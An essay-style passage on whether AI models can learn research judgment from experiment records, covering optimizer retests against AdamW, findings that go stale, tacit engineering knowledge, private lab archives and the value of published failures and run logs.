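A model trained on the original papers would learn that most new optimizers are about twice as fast as AdamW. Pooling the papers wouldn't help, since nearly all of them overstate the speedup. But some papers report how carefully the baseline was tuned. With enough claims and fair retests of them, a model could learn to rely on comparisons like the one in the SOAP paper and discount the others. The Marin study provides such retests for ten optimizers. Its public logs also include poor and good settings for each optimizer, so a model trained on them can compare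 the optimizers at their best settings.

The Marin researchers ranked an optimizer called Muon above one called Mars, while another careful team, working at about the same time, found the opposite. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. The other team apparently worked with one to eight graphics cards and used batches of at most 100,000 tokens in its most thoroughly tuned experiments. The Marin team had 128 of Google's chips, which only large batches keep busy, and used batches of at least 400,000 tokens. The two rankings alone seem contradictory, but a model trained on the logs as well could learn that the better optimizer depends on the batch size.

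### Muon's shrinking advantage

The Marin study also found that the speed-ups shrank as models grew. Muon, which adjusts each table of weights as a whole instead of number by number, was up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers fitted a curve to their results and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. A model trained only on results from small networks would not have learned that Muon's advantage shrinks with scale.

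Three months later, Qiu and colleagues reported that Muon's advantage stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters if researchers adjusted the settings correctly as the model grew. With the wrong adjustments, the advantage quickly disappeared. In June 2026, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, by Wen, Dang and colleagues, described another remedy, which three of the Marin researchers helped to find. It holds the overall size of the weights and of each update constant. With this change, Muon kept an advantage of 20% to 30% at up to 1.2 billion parameters.

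The summary "Muon's advantage fades with size" was reasonable in September 2025 but misleading by the following summer. The measurements are still correct under the original tuning rules, and a model that learned those conditions along with the result would not be misled.

A finding can also stop applying once people adopt it. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Nanochat, a training project that already used Muon. A simple method predicted the effect of switching to a variant of Muon by averaging the results of similar changes in other projects. Most of those changes had helped, so it predicted that the project's measure of loss would improve by 0.018. The switch made it worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, which saw no past records but knew the project's existing recipe, predicted that it would worsen by 0.035.

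Advice about using models also goes out of date. According to *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026), telling a model to reason step by step can be redundant or even disruptive with newer models that have already learned to do so.

Much of the literature on language models reports tests of models that were already behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 12,668 papers that tested language models, mostly in fields such as medicine, law and education. On an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date of testing for most papers, and in the 746 that stated it, the median gap was only 3.5 points.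 They also stress that a result from an old model isn't necessarily wrong about newer ones.

Developers can update a model by fine-tuning it on newer records, as Google's researchers did when they adapted OmniPred to later studies. Zhang and colleagues expect their predictor to adapt to new kinds of training runs in the same way. But someone has to run the new experiments first. Good advice would save the most money on the first few runs of a new architecture or a much larger model, when there are hardly any records to learn from.

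### What an engineer can't write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a face, which we can pick out of a thousand others without being able to say how. He called such knowledge tacit. People pass it on mostly by working together, so it is largely missing from papers.

Suppose an engineer watching a training run notices something odd in the loss curve. She considers changing the data, but instead stops the run, lowers the learning rate and starts again. Her code and logs preserve some of this.

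| What she knows | In the code | In the run logs |
|---|---|---|
| The exact settings and steps, including details a paper would omit | Yes | Most settings |
| How badly the first learning rate worked | No | Yes, if she keeps the stopped run |
| What looked odd about the curve | No | Only the curve and the point where she stopped |
| Why she didn't change the data | No | No |

If a model can learn from thousands of loss curves which ones end badly, it doesn't need an engineer to explain what looked odd. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between being able to describe a part of the training process, program it, and predict its effect on a run. Models can learn the first two from textbooks and code, but predicting a run is closer to the engineer's tacit skill. To test it, the researchers showed models two finished loss curves and two sets of settings from the same experiment, and asked which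 settings had produced which curve. The strongest models were right 82% to 86% of the time, though three of the nine did no better than guessing. The best models have therefore learned some of what engineers know by feel.

The last row of the table is harder to recover. Air Street Press's *AI needs science's search history* describes what statisticians call the selective labels problem. If a laboratory considers five experiments and runs one, it learns the result of only that one. A model trained on its records can learn to choose as the laboratory does, but not whether the other four would have been better. It can also learn choices that reflect a local limitation rather than good judgment. In the optimizer studies, a model trained only on the records of the team with a few graphics cards might predict that small batches are best, when they may only have suited the team's hardware.

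One remedy is for researchers to occasionally try their second choice and record how it turned out. Another is to record their discussions. Alasdair Russell, who leads a genome-editing group at Cambridge, has begun logging his group's conversations as a branching graph of ideas, including those they quietly dropped. To be useful for training, such a record has to include what people expected before they knew the result, because afterwards they tend to remember the result as having been obvious. It will still omit anything they never put into words.

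### What the laboratories keep

Large AI companies have records that no outsider sees, including logs of failed runs, results from models too expensive for universities to train, and years of internal messages about what to try next. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on models learning from records like these. Companies have published some work that uses their own research records, but it falls well short of what he describes.

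Google trained OmniPred and OptFormer on records of its own tuning experiments, but those records contain settings and results without the reasoning behind them.

Wang and colleagues, a team led from Amazon, used 2,653 records of their own experiments, which had taken about 172,000 GPU hours. They put the records in Claude Opus 5's prompt instead of training a model on them, then had Claude predict the effects of untested changes. Records from the same project raised the average rank correlation between its predictions and the results from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on five pretraining projects, records from other projects raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73.

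The records also mattered more than the choice of model. On one project, the weakest of 13 models did better with the records than the strongest without them. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at low effort increased it to 0.89. A company with a large archive could therefore have an advantage over outsiders who use the same model. Much of that advantage may not need a language model, though, since averaging the results of similar past experiments scored 0.78 on that project.

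Anthropic has tested whether models can improve on its staff's decisions, Air Street Press reports. The company took 129 points from work sessions in early 2026 where a person had taken a detour, showed models the work up to then and asked what to do next. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the person's choice 64% of the time, but Anthropic had picked moments when the person could have done better. At 127 other points, where the person had chosen well, the models improved on the choice only about 20% of the time. The report doesn't describe any training on the sessions.

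Even a complete private archive would have some of the same gaps as the public record. It would include failures but not the experiments that nobody ran. If everyone at a company used the same badly tuned baseline, the archive would contain that error thousands of times. Because the archive is private, outsiders also couldn't tell whether a model had found something new or had read it in an engineer's message.

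### Publishing the failures

The *Journal of Negative Results in Biomedicine* opened in 2002 and closed in 2017, after publishing about 200 papers. Its publisher said other journals now accepted such work. Air Street Press suspects that few people wanted to read about failures and that fewer still wanted to write them up, since doing so did little for their careers. *Reproducibility* (2025) finds that AI researchers seldom publish negative results either, and recommends more funding for workshops that publish them. Chauhan wants public databases of null results that developers can train models on.

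A failure is much less useful if nobody knows why it happened. The first paper in the biomedical journal looked at 234 negative studies and found that only 30% discussed whether they were large enough to detect an effect. Lee proposes labelling each failure to show whether the method was flawed, a sound test showed the idea was wrong, or the cause is unclear. If the records don't distinguish bad ideas from bugs in the code, a model trained on them might learn to avoid good ideas.

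Publishing logs takes less effort than writing up each run, because the software has already written them. The Marin researchers released the logs of their optimizer runs, Qiu and colleagues released theirs, and Zhao and colleagues published a benchmark and a database built from thousands of public runs. These releases include many settings that didn't work well, which researchers would never have described one by one in a paper.

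Many public logs are too sparse to be much use. Claude Opus 5 had a forecasting skill of 0.31 on runs posted to Hugging Face's model-sharing site, compared with 0.43 to 0.70 on the three sets of runs that Zhao and colleagues had selected for quality. The posted logs had about 7 measurements for every 59 in the selected logs. Thinning the selected logs to the same density and adding similar noise reproduced 95% of the gap in how closely the best-fitting curve could match the runs. Recording more measurements would take the people who post these runs very little effort, but they have to do it during training, because nobody can recover the missing values without repeating the run.
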